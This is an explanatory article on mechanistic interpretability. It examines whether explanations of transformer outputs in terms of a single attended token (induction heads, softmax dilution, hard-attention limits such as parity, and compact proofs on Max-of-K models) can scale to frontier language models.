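# Can Explaining a Network by the One Token It Attends To Scale to Frontier Language Models?

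## What it means to explain a network by the one token it attends to

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining its internal parts as well as its behaviour. Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly all other large language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares mechanistic interpretability to a programmer trying to turn a compiled binary back into readable source code.

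A transformer contains attention heads, components that carry information from one place in a text to another. For certain tasks, researchers can say that a head attends to one particular word and copies the information held there to the output, and that this copy is the answer. Explanations this simple exist for tiny models and for narrow tasks in larger ones. It is harder to say whether they exist for the most capable models, and what a person who had one would know. Both answers depend on details of how a transformer works.

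### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. After each input token, the model produces a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

Inside the model, every position in the text has its own vector, a long list of numbers. At the start the vector encodes just the token at that position and, in many designs, its place in the sequence. A stack of layers then adds to it, one layer after another. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads read the vectors at the current and earlier positions and add information to the current one. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of simple nonlinear units) reads the vector at one position and adds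 to that same position, with no access to any other. If x_i is the vector at position i, a layer does this:

x_i ← x_i + (outputs of all the layer's heads at i)

x_i ← x_i + MLP(x_i)

The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus the output of every head and MLP. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), spells out this sum, leaving aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates it slightly. The sum lets researchers ask how much each component contributed to a given logit.

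An MLP processes each position separately, so if the answer at the end of a text depends on a word near the beginning, some attention head must have carried the information there. Attention is therefore the natural place to look for a one-sentence explanation, but it is only part of the network. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to Elhage and colleagues, who developed most of their theory on models without MLPs.

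### What one head computes

A head has four matrices of learned numbers, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. From the vector at the current position i it computes a query, q_i = W_Q x_i. From the vector at each position j, up to and including i, it computes a key, k_j = W_K x_j, and a value, v_j = W_V x_j. The score of position j is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of d, the length of these smaller vectors:

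s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

A function named softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

The head then adds a weighted average of the values to the residual stream at i, after one more matrix:

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The exponential easily makes the weights lopsided, so a head can attend almost entirely to one token. If one position out of a hundred scores 8 and the rest score 0, that position gets a weight of about 0.97, and the head's output is nearly W_O W_V applied to that position's vector.

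W_Q and W_K appear only in the scores, and W_V and W_O only in what the head moves. Elhage and colleagues named these halves the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, which determines what it copies. To show that the halves are separate, they suggest a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention weight, then runs again with those weights held fixed. In an attention-only model, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, which makes it easy to analyse, but it leaves out the computation that produced the weights.

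Newer models alter some of these parts. For example, rotary position encoding makes the match between query and key depend on how far apart the two positions are. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) expected their analysis of QK circuits in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to extend to every common attention design they knew of.

### An induction head, step by step

The standard example is the induction head. If a text contains A B and later A again, a good guess for the next token is B. Kamath and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt of this kind, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally".

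Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads in different layers that does this in small models:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it and copies what it finds. The vector at B now encodes two facts: the token here is B, and the token before it was A.
2. In a later layer, at the second A, the induction head computes a query from the fact that the current token is A.
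3. Its keys draw on the other kind of fact, the identity of the preceding token. The key at B matches the query, so B's position gets a high score and, after softmax, most of the weight.
4. The OV circuit reads "the token here is B" and writes a vector that raises the logit of B.

A one-layer model cannot contain this circuit, because the match in step 3 needs information written by a head in an earlier layer. If A has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink, and adds almost nothing. To check this account, Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics about which words usually go together could not have helped. In larger models, some induction heads also match tokens that are only similar in meaning or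 sound.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The head attended to B and copied it" sounds like one statement. As an explanation of the model's output it makes three:

- **Selection.** The head picks out this position, and does so by a rule that someone can state.
- **Copying.** What the head writes to the output is the content held at that position.
- **Sufficiency.** Nothing else in the network matters much to the output on this task.

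Any of these can be false while the other two hold. An earlier analysis of the Aunt Sally prompt, for example, left selection unexplained. It traced the output back to the first "Sally" with the attention weights held fixed, which amounts to saying that the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues remark, "This is not a useful explanation of the model's computation!" They wanted to know why the weight fell on that token. When they broke the scores down, the heads at the final "Aunt" appeared to combine two rules, a general preference for names and a specific one for names of aunts and uncles. The textbook rule, "attend to whatever followed this token last time", would have produced the same attention weights here, but different ones on a text where "Aunt" had been followed by something other than a name. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing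 Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, still wrote that the field lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token, and proposed a way to split the space of queries and keys into readable parts.

The copying explanation fails in a French example from the same model. Asked for the opposite of "petit" (small), Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand" (big). Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carries the information, taking in features for "small" and outputting features for "large". A feature is a direction in the model's activity that stands for some recognisable property. Someone who saw only the attended word would predict the wrong answer. When the researchers suppressed features for "opposite" on the query side, the model moved towards "petit" and French words of similar meaning.

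Sufficiency is the claim researchers most often leave unexamined, and it is probably the hardest to establish in a large model. To change the answer to the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending, a later head starts to attend in its place. When they froze the attention weights of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect.

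Some researchers ask for more than these three claims. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) discusses a strict definition under which a mechanistic explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, even the induction head is only one component of an explanation. A complete explanation would also cover how the model identifies the input as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to an earlier token to predicting it.

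### A position is not a token

Strictly, a head attends to a position and reads the vector there, though it is convenient to say that it attends to a token. In the first layer the distinction matters little, because the vector encodes the token at that position and not much else. By the middle of the network, the vector holds whatever earlier heads and MLPs have written to it, which can include facts about other words or about the text as a whole.

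Elhage and colleagues list three ways an earlier head can affect a later one. Its output can enter the later head's keys and change which positions match, as in the induction circuit. It can also enter the queries and change what counts as a match, or enter the values and change what the later head copies. The later head's attention weights show none of this. A picture of the induction head shows a line from the second A to B, but not the previous-token head that the line depends on.

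*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku where the attended token is irrelevant. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head in the middle layers attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The vector at "a" contained a feature for Zambia, which an earlier head had written there by attending from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight on "a" dropped to 0.08. The median weight with 51 other African countries was 0.27, so a mismatch between countries seems to be part of the rule, though it doesn't account for the whole 0.87.

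A single-token explanation can be true and still leave out nearly all of the computation. Suppose a model works out the answer to a hard question in its first forty layers and stores the result in the vector at one position. A head in layer 41 then attends to that position and copies the answer to the output. The explanation "this head attends to that position and copies the answer" is true, and selection, copying and even sufficiency might all hold for this last step, but it doesn't cover how the first forty layers produced the answer.

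### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about attention weights before induction heads were named. In the 2010s, many text classification papers highlighted the words with high attention weights, as if these were the reasons for the prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this assumption on BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions, with an attention layer added on top.

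Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give different outputs. Neither was true in most of their tests. On film reviews from the IMDB website, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient measure (how much the prediction moves when a word's input changes slightly) was about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One negative review had a high weight on "waste". When Jain and Wallace constructed other weights that favoured "was", the prediction stayed at 0.01. The exceptions included hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words are near-certain evidence and different weights did change the output.

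Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with its other parameters, so weights set by hand, separately for each text, do not come from any trained model. They added that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second explanation does not refute the first.

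Their experiments also showed that some of the test cases were poor. A classifier of news articles scored 0.960 on F1 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) with the weights fixed to be equal across all words, against 0.964 with learned attention. The model barely needed attention for this task, so attention could hardly explain its output. In another test they used weights from a trained BiLSTM to guide a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the IMDB reviews, this network scored 0.905 with those weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model they had trained to attend elsewhere while making the same predictions. So the learned weights did carry information about which words matter in the IMDB reviews, but on a dataset about anaemia, the weights from the model trained to attend elsewhere did just as well.

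Neither pair of authors studied transformers, and according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), later work has held that the answer depends heavily on the task. The result that carries over best to transformers is a side comparison by Jain and Wallace. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from about 0.37 to 0.65. They suspected that the BiLSTM lowered the correlation because it can mix every word of the text into the vector at each position, while the highlighted picture assigns the weight to the original word. The middle layers of a transformer also mix words in this way.

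Attention weights can also mislead because a head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights, and the value vector at a resting position is small. A weight of 0.9 on the first token of a text may therefore add almost nothing to the output. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector before drawing their diagrams.

### Testing for cause: ablation and patching

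To find out whether a component matters, researchers change it and see how the output changes. In ablation, they replace its activity with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its activity on some other input. If the behaviour persists, either the component was not necessary for it or another part of the network took over its role, as in the Aunt Sally case.

Activation patching is more targeted. Take the prompt with "Aunt Sally" and a second prompt that differs only in having "Aunt Maria". As a measure of behaviour M, use the logit of "Sally" minus the logit of "Maria" at the end. Suppose that M is +6 on the Sally prompt and −6 on the Maria prompt. Now run the Maria prompt, but overwrite one head's output at the last position with the output from the Sally run, and suppose that M rises to +3. The share of the difference that this head carries is

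(M_patched − M_Maria) / (M_Sally − M_Maria) = (3 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 0.75

The choice of prompts determines which claim the experiment tests. The attended position is the same in both of these prompts, so the swap is evidence about copying. Testing selection requires two prompts that differ in the correct position to attend to, and then patching only the attention weights.

For a whole circuit, meaning a small set of components and the connections between them, Barez and colleagues define two scores. Necessity is the fraction of performance that disappears when researchers ablate the circuit. Sufficiency is the fraction that remains when they ablate everything else. Researchers often call a circuit faithful if it does well on both, though faithfulness in general means how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. According to the survey, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and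 sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behaviour. This leaves a fifth or more to parts the explanation doesn't mention. The scores also apply only to the prompts used to compute them. A circuit that is faithful on a thousand sentences of one form may not be faithful on the full distribution, the whole range of text the model handles.

### From toy models to frontier models

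The models in this literature vary widely in size. The smallest are toy models that researchers train for study, such as the Max-of-K model, which has one layer and one head and outputs the largest number in a list, and the two-layer attention-only models in which researchers first found induction heads. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 124 million parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla has 80 layers and 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers and 175 billion. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 production model that was the small model in its range and is now well behind the frontier. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described frontier models as often having hundreds of layers and billions or trillions of parameters.

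The number of ways for heads to interact grows faster than the number of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and about 9,500 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. GPT-3, with 96 heads in each layer, has about 42 million such pairs. The evidence also gets weaker as models grow. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large models.

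## What a head that selects one token can and cannot compute

In the simplest single-token explanation, a head puts all its weight on one position. A softmax head can only approximate this, because the exponential of any score is positive, so every position the head can see gets some weight. The approximation is closer when the target's score is further above the others and when there are fewer other positions.

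### How large a margin a head needs

Suppose a head can attend to n positions. One of them, the target, scores Δ higher than the rest, which all have the same score. Adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so let the rivals score 0 and the target Δ. The target then contributes e^Δ to the sum, each of the n − 1 rivals contributes 1, and the target's weight is

A = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

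Solving for the margin that gives the target a weight of p:

Δ = ln(n − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p))

| Positions | Margin for a weight of 0.5 | Margin for a weight of 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 18.4 |

Each tenfold increase in length adds only about 2.3 to the required margin. But if the margin Δ stays at 11.5, the weight on the target token falls from 0.99 at 1,000 tokens to 0.09 at a million.

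In real text, rival tokens have different scores, and those with scores closest to the target's reduce its weight the most. If a single rival scores 1 below the target, the target's weight is at most 0.73, however low the other tokens score.

### Attention spreads out as the input grows

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that the scores in a given trained model are bounded, which limits how much weight a head can put on one token. If δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a head gives, no weight over n tokens can exceed e^δ / n, which goes to zero as n grows.

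The theorem shows that δ stays bounded in a transformer under four assumptions: the vocabulary is finite, every layer is a continuous function, heads attend over the whole input, and the softmax temperature (a number that divides the scores) is above zero. The proof goes layer by layer. Finitely many token vectors fit inside a bounded region. A continuous MLP maps this region to another bounded one, and an attention head outputs a weighted average, which can't leave the region that its inputs span. So queries, keys and their dot products stay bounded at every input length.

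The theorem doesn't give a length at which the spreading starts to hurt, because that depends on the gap δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in Gemma 2B and 7B, two small open models from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B the gap averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. By the margin formula, a head with the average gap could give one token out of 4,000 at most 7 percent of its weight, even if all the others had the lowest score. A head with the largest gap could give it 99.8 percent. At this length, then, some heads in Gemma 2B could select one token almost perfectly, but a typical head could not.

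They also trained a network with a single head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The training sets had up to 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6 percent on 16 items, 53.8 percent on 1,024 and 12.4 percent on 16,384. Some of this loss occurs because the head sometimes gives the wrong item the highest score on large sets. Setting the temperature to zero after training would then make the head put all its weight on the wrong item, so they advise against it. Lowering the temperature only when the weights are too spread out raised accuracy on 1,024 items to 57.7 percent.

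A transformer can give the right answer even when the target's weight is small. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) studied one of the simplest selection tasks, which is to accept a string of 0s and 1s if it starts with a 1. They built a transformer by hand in which every position except the first contributes exactly zero. Its output has the correct sign at any length, though its confidence falls towards 50% as the string gets longer. In a trained network, the other positions are unlikely to contribute exactly zero. Once the margin drops to ln(n − 1), the target's weight is one half, and at or below that margin the other positions can together override the first. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of 10 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000, accuracy was hardly better than guessing.

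They fixed this by multiplying every score by ln n. A margin of Δ then becomes Δ ln n, and the target's weight becomes n^Δ / (n^Δ + n − 1). With Δ = 1 this weight stays just above one half at every length, and with Δ = 2 it approaches 1 as the text grows. The retrained networks reached perfect accuracy on the long strings. When English-to-Vietnamese translation models were trained on short sentences and tested on long ones, the change raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths.

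*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to retrieve documents from inputs of around a million tokens to this dilution. It tests two kinds of fix, making scores grow with length and shortlisting documents before softmax. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes the same two kinds. A shortlist works because it limits softmax to a fixed number of candidates, and *DashAttention* (2026) includes a proof that softmax over only the k highest scores does not disperse. The theorem assumes that heads attend over everything, so it does not apply to models that use a shortlist. Explanations of selection in these models must also be longer, because they have to cover how a token got onto the shortlist as well as how it was selected from it.

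### What hard attention can do

To study selection without these complications, theorists use an idealised head with unique hard attention. It gives a weight of 1 to the position with the highest score and 0 to every other, and breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. The margin formula gives these weights as Δ goes to infinity. The usual test is language recognition, in which a network reads a string of symbols and should accept it only if it belongs to a given set of strings, called a language.

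Lookup is easy for a head that selects one token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the standard construction, which represents each vocabulary item as a vector with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0s elsewhere, so the dot product of query and key is highest where the two items match.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, describe a lookup task close to the one that induction heads perform. The input alternates letters and digits. The network must replace each digit with the one that followed the same letter the previous time it appeared, or with a question mark if the letter is new. For example, a3b2b1a2c1a1c3 becomes a?b?b2a3c?a2c1. Selecting heads can do this in two layers, much like the induction circuit, with each digit attending to the nearest earlier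 digit that follows the same letter.

Some tasks that seem to require the whole string are also possible, because one symbol can settle them. To check that a string contains only 1s, a head can select a 0 if there is one, and the network then rejects the string. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) describes a two-layer network, with one head in each layer, that recognises palindromes in a similar way. In the first layer, each position attends to its mirror image and records whether the two symbols match. In the second, the head selects a recorded mismatch if there is one.

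### What it cannot do

Parity is whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so no single bit determines it. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that no hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads can compute parity at every length.

In the proof, an adversary takes any such network and fixes a small share of the input, say 1 percent, to symbols chosen so that the heads attend to almost nothing else. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c doesn't grow with the length of the string. So in a long enough string, some bit that the adversary left free has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the right answer but not the network's. The argument holds regardless of the size of the parameters, the form of the MLPs or the precision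 of the numbers.

For the same reason, the network cannot compute majority, which is whether a string has at least as many 1s as 0s. When 99 percent of the symbols are still free, the correct answer can still be yes or no, but the network's answer depends on only c of those symbols.

Hao and colleagues extended the limit by showing that anything a transformer with unique hard attention can recognise is in AC0, the class of problems solvable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth is fixed and whose size grows at most polynomially with input length. The proof requires a fixed number of layers and heads, but puts almost no restrictions on what the network's vectors contain or how its layers process them. Furst, Saxe and Sipser had proved in 1984 that parity and majority are outside AC0.

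AC0 is only an upper limit on the problems such a network can solve. Yang and colleagues showed that one version of the model recognises exactly the star-free languages. In this version, each position can attend only to positions on one side of it, never to itself, and has no encoding of its place in the sequence. A language is star-free if it can be defined from single symbols using only "or", "not" and "followed by", without an operator for unlimited repetition.

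For example, the language containing the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on is star-free. Its strings are exactly those that don't start with b, don't end with a, and never contain aa or bb, and a selecting head can check for a violation of each condition. The language of strings made up only of an even number of a's is not star-free, because no local violation distinguishes an odd length from an even one. A network that also receives a suitable encoding of position can recognize this language by checking whether the last position is even. It still can't compute parity, which depends on the content of the string and not only on its length.

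### Tasks that need an average

A head that spreads its weight evenly can compute the fraction of 1s in a string, which a head that selects one token cannot. If W_Q and W_K are zero, every score is 0 and each of the n symbols gets weight 1/n. If the value is 1 at each symbol 1 and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs k/n, where k is the number of 1s. For the string 10110 it outputs 0.6, and an MLP can detect that the 1s are in the majority because this is above 0.5.

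No single token can explain this head's output, because each position has a weight of 0.2 and none contains the answer by itself. But "the head computes the proportion of 1s" is as short and clear as any account of copying, so a computation can have a simple explanation that doesn't point to one token. Checking whether brackets balance by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets also requires this kind of counting.

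Chiang and Cholak used such a head to build a transformer that computes parity exactly, with two layers of two heads each:

1. A head in the first layer averages over the string to get k/n, and also 1/n.
2. An MLP uses these to mark the position whose number is k. If the string has seven 1s, it marks position 7.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and the other favours even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if the mark is at an odd position and negative if it is at an even one.

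This network made no mistakes when tested on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but its output shrinks towards zero as strings get longer. This is consistent with a lemma by Hahn, which states that with ordinary soft attention and fixed parameters, changing one symbol of the input changes the output by an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the length of the string.

A hard-attention head that averages over all positions tied for the top score can compute majority. However, *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) proves that transformers with such heads and floating-point numbers stay within TC0, which extends AC0 with gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, report the same limit for softmax transformers whose numerical precision grows logarithmically with input length.

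Softmax transformers with a fixed number of bits are limited to AC0, because a weight of 1/n eventually becomes too small to represent. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) cites a proof by Jerad and colleagues that unique hard attention can express everything a fixed-precision softmax transformer can. Real hardware has fixed precision, so for very long inputs the idealised head that selects one token is more realistic than it looks.

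### More layers, and reasoning in writing

Stacking heads lets a later head search for something that an earlier one computed, as in the lookup and palindrome examples. Yang and colleagues proved that, for their hard-attention transformers, every additional layer makes some new task possible. For example, detecting a run of k + 1 a's in a string of a's, b's and c's, ignoring any c's in between, takes k + 1 layers. But any fixed number of layers stays within AC0, so stacked selecting heads still cannot compute parity at all lengths.

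These limits all apply to a single forward pass, in which the model reads the input and answers at once. A model that writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers runs a new pass for every token and can attend to what it has already written. This makes parity easy, even though it has no single-token solution in one pass. On the input 1011, the model can write the running tally 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means "odd so far" and 0 means "even so far". Each new entry depends on two tokens, the previous entry and the next unread bit, which two heads can fetch and an MLP can combine.

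How much this adds depends on how much the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal compared three amounts:

- A number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input length (about ten for 1,000 tokens) adds little.
- A number proportional to the input length is enough to recognise every regular language, which means any task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading. Parity is one of these.
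- A number polynomial in the input length gives exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

For the last two they assumed heads that average over ties, positions that cannot attend to themselves, and a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) later showed that softmax transformers with a chain of thought and relative position encodings can in principle carry out any computation. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) derives how long the chain of thought must be for transformers with unique hard attention to compute parity, multiply, find a median, or decide whether a path connects two points in a graph.

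In the usual proofs, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer records each move in its text. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, the hard part is working out which symbol is now under the machine's reading head. The transformer adds up all past moves to get the current location, finds the most recent step at which the machine was there, and reads what it wrote. Adding up the moves requires averaging over the whole record, but finding the step and reading the symbol are lookups. So even a fully general computation can consist of steps with short explanations, though explaining the final answer would require following all of them.

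Only some of the limits on one pass are proved unconditionally. The theorems on hard attention and parity are, but the claim that a softmax transformer cannot decide in one pass whether a path leads from one point to another in a directed graph depends on unproved conjectures about complexity classes. As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 is smaller than P as an open question.

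### What a trained model does

These theorems concern which computations some setting of the parameters can produce, but training may never find that setting. Chiang and Cholak tried to train transformers of the same shape as their parity construction, under many configurations, and none learned the task. When they started from their exact solution and varied the one parameter that computes k/n, the error rose and fell so rapidly that a tiny change ruined the result. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) also describes parity as extremely hard to train, although softmax transformers can express it. On this task, trained networks behave more like the hard-attention model than like the softmax model they implement.

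The impossibility results also do not rule out good performance at practical lengths. Hahn points out that a transformer can compute parity perfectly up to any fixed maximum length if its layers, heads or parameters can grow with that maximum. A large model might therefore compute the parity of 20-bit strings using only heads that select one token. It is also unclear how closely the theory of hard attention describes softmax transformers. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) shows that soft attention can imitate several kinds of hard attention, but only with additions such as a temperature that changes with input length or position encodings that grow without bound.

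The fact that one selecting head could do a task is weak evidence that a trained model does it that way. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) tests this on strings of several types of brackets, nested up to a fixed depth. The obvious solution by selection is to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open and close it. Two-layer transformers trained on the task typically had attention patterns that did not match this solution. The paper proves that, for a two-layer network with a very simple first layer, perfect prediction requires only that the attention weights satisfy a certain balance condition, and many patterns that look nothing like the obvious solution satisfy it. But Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues in which transformers trained on bracket languages did learn to put nearly all their second-layer attention on one position.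 Different networks can evidently learn the same task with different attention patterns, so finding out which one a given model uses requires examining that model.

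## Proofs about tiny models and the standard of full understanding

Some networks are small enough for researchers to prove theorems about them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on Max-of-K, the task of outputting the largest of K numbers, which has an obvious single-token solution. They worked out how the trained networks do the task and used that explanation to construct proofs about the networks' accuracy.

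### A network that outputs the largest number

Each network has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. In the main experiments, the input is a list of four numbers from 0 to 63, each a single token, and the vector at each position has 32 entries. This gives each network 8,320 parameters and about 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks, which were right on 99.92 percent of lists on average.

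The network gives its answer at the last position. Apart from some small terms for position, the logit of each possible answer t is

logit(t) = Σ_j A_j C(x_j, t) + D(x_last, t)

Here x_j is the number at position j, and A_j is the attention weight on it. C(x, t) is what the OV circuit adds to the logit of t when the head attends to the number x. D is the last number's effect on the output through the direct path, which bypasses the head.

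These terms give all three parts of a single-token explanation. For selection, a number's score rises steadily with its size, by an average of 1.236 for each increase of 1, and hardly depends on which number comes last. After softmax, each number gets about e^1.236 ≈ 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. In the list 12, 63, 40, 5, the head puts practically all its weight on 63.

For copying, attending to a number raises that number's logit more than any other, by about 21.7 on average. This fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but that matters only when every number in the list is that small, which happens in about 0.01 percent of lists. For sufficiency, the entries of D average only 2.5 in size, and the position terms are also negligible. Few networks are likely to fit a single-token explanation better than this one does.

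### Turning the explanation into a proof

A proof here consists of a computation on the network's parameters, which outputs a number b, and a general argument that any network of this shape has an accuracy of at least the b computed from its parameters. The argument is short, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the computation.

One easy proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^40 operations. Another notes that accuracy cannot be below zero, which takes no operations but is useless. A proof between these extremes has to handle many lists at once, and this works only if the lists in each group behave alike. Gross and colleagues therefore use proof length to measure how much an explanation compresses the network's behaviour.

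Gross and colleagues measure faithfulness by how tight the bound is. An ordinary ablation replaces values in the network with zeros or averages, but a proof has to allow for the worst values that the unexplained parts could take. They call this a pessimal ablation. Whatever the explanation leaves out therefore lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

They wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. These are the average results for some of them:

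| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2^40 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9845 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.832 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified QK circuit | 2^22 | 0.797 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified QK circuit and direct path | 2^22 | 0.627 |
| The same, with the cheapest check of the QK circuit | 2^21 | about 0.3 |

The strategies in the last three rows save little or no computation at this size, but the computation they need grows more slowly as the vocabulary and the vectors get larger. A revised version of the paper has looser bounds for some strategies (0.953 for the cubic proof and 0.702 for the sub-cubic one) and shows the same trade-off.

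The cubic proof is about 30,000 times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than two percentage points lower. It works because softmax divides every position's contribution to the logits by the same total, so whether a wrong answer beats the right one depends on the sign of a sum with one term per position. Suppose the largest number and the last number are fixed. If a wrong answer loses when all the other positions hold 40, and also loses when they all hold 12, then it loses on any mixture of 40s and 12s. So it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are on the order of 64^3 of these, which is why the proof is called cubic.

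To be shorter still, a proof has to avoid checking every triple of numbers. The sub-cubic proofs check pairs and then combine the worst cases, which can give a bound far below the true margin. Suppose a margin is the sum of two terms, f and g, which both depend on a number y that can be 1 or 2. If f is 0 and g is 10 when y = 1, and f is 10 and g is 0 when y = 2, the margin is always 10. But f and g each have a minimum of 0, at different values of y, so a proof that adds the minimums can only guarantee a margin of 0.

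Knowing the network helps here. If g depends almost entirely on y, the proof can move g's average for each y into f before taking minimums, which recovers the full 10 in the example. Without this trick, the sub-cubic bound drops from 0.832 to 0.758. For some of the simplified proofs, leaving out such tricks lowers the guarantee to about 0.000003.

The same strategies work on longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees at least 88.4 percent accuracy. This result is good evidence that an explanation can cover a set of inputs far too large to check one by one. But the network is the same tiny size, and Gross and colleagues leave open whether the approach can work on larger models.

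### Structureless noise

The shortest proofs lose a lot even though the explanation is nearly right, and selection is the clearest case. The scores for every pair of numbers (the last number and the number it attends to) form a 64-by-64 matrix. If the rule were exactly "larger numbers score higher, whatever the last number is", this matrix would have rank one, so a single pattern would account for all of it. Singular values measure the strength of each pattern in a matrix. Across the 151 networks, the largest singular value averages about 7,800 and the second about 13, so the rule is very nearly exact.

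This matrix is the product of four smaller ones: the token vectors, W_Q, W_K and the token vectors again. Extracting the main pattern from the product and bounding the rest lowers the guaranteed accuracy only slightly. Simplifying each of the four matrices separately takes less computation, but the guaranteed accuracy then falls below one half. Each factor is a main part plus a small residue, so multiplying them out gives 16 terms, 15 of which contain at least one residue. The guarantee has to hold even if all 15 combine in the most harmful way, unless the proof rules that out.

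In the real network, the residues mostly cancel, as random errors usually do. A sum of 1,000 terms that are each +1 or −1 at random is typically about 30 away from zero, while the worst case is 1,000. Gross and colleagues call the problem compounding structureless noise. The only way they found to show that the residues are harmless was to multiply out the matrices, which is the work a short proof avoids. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

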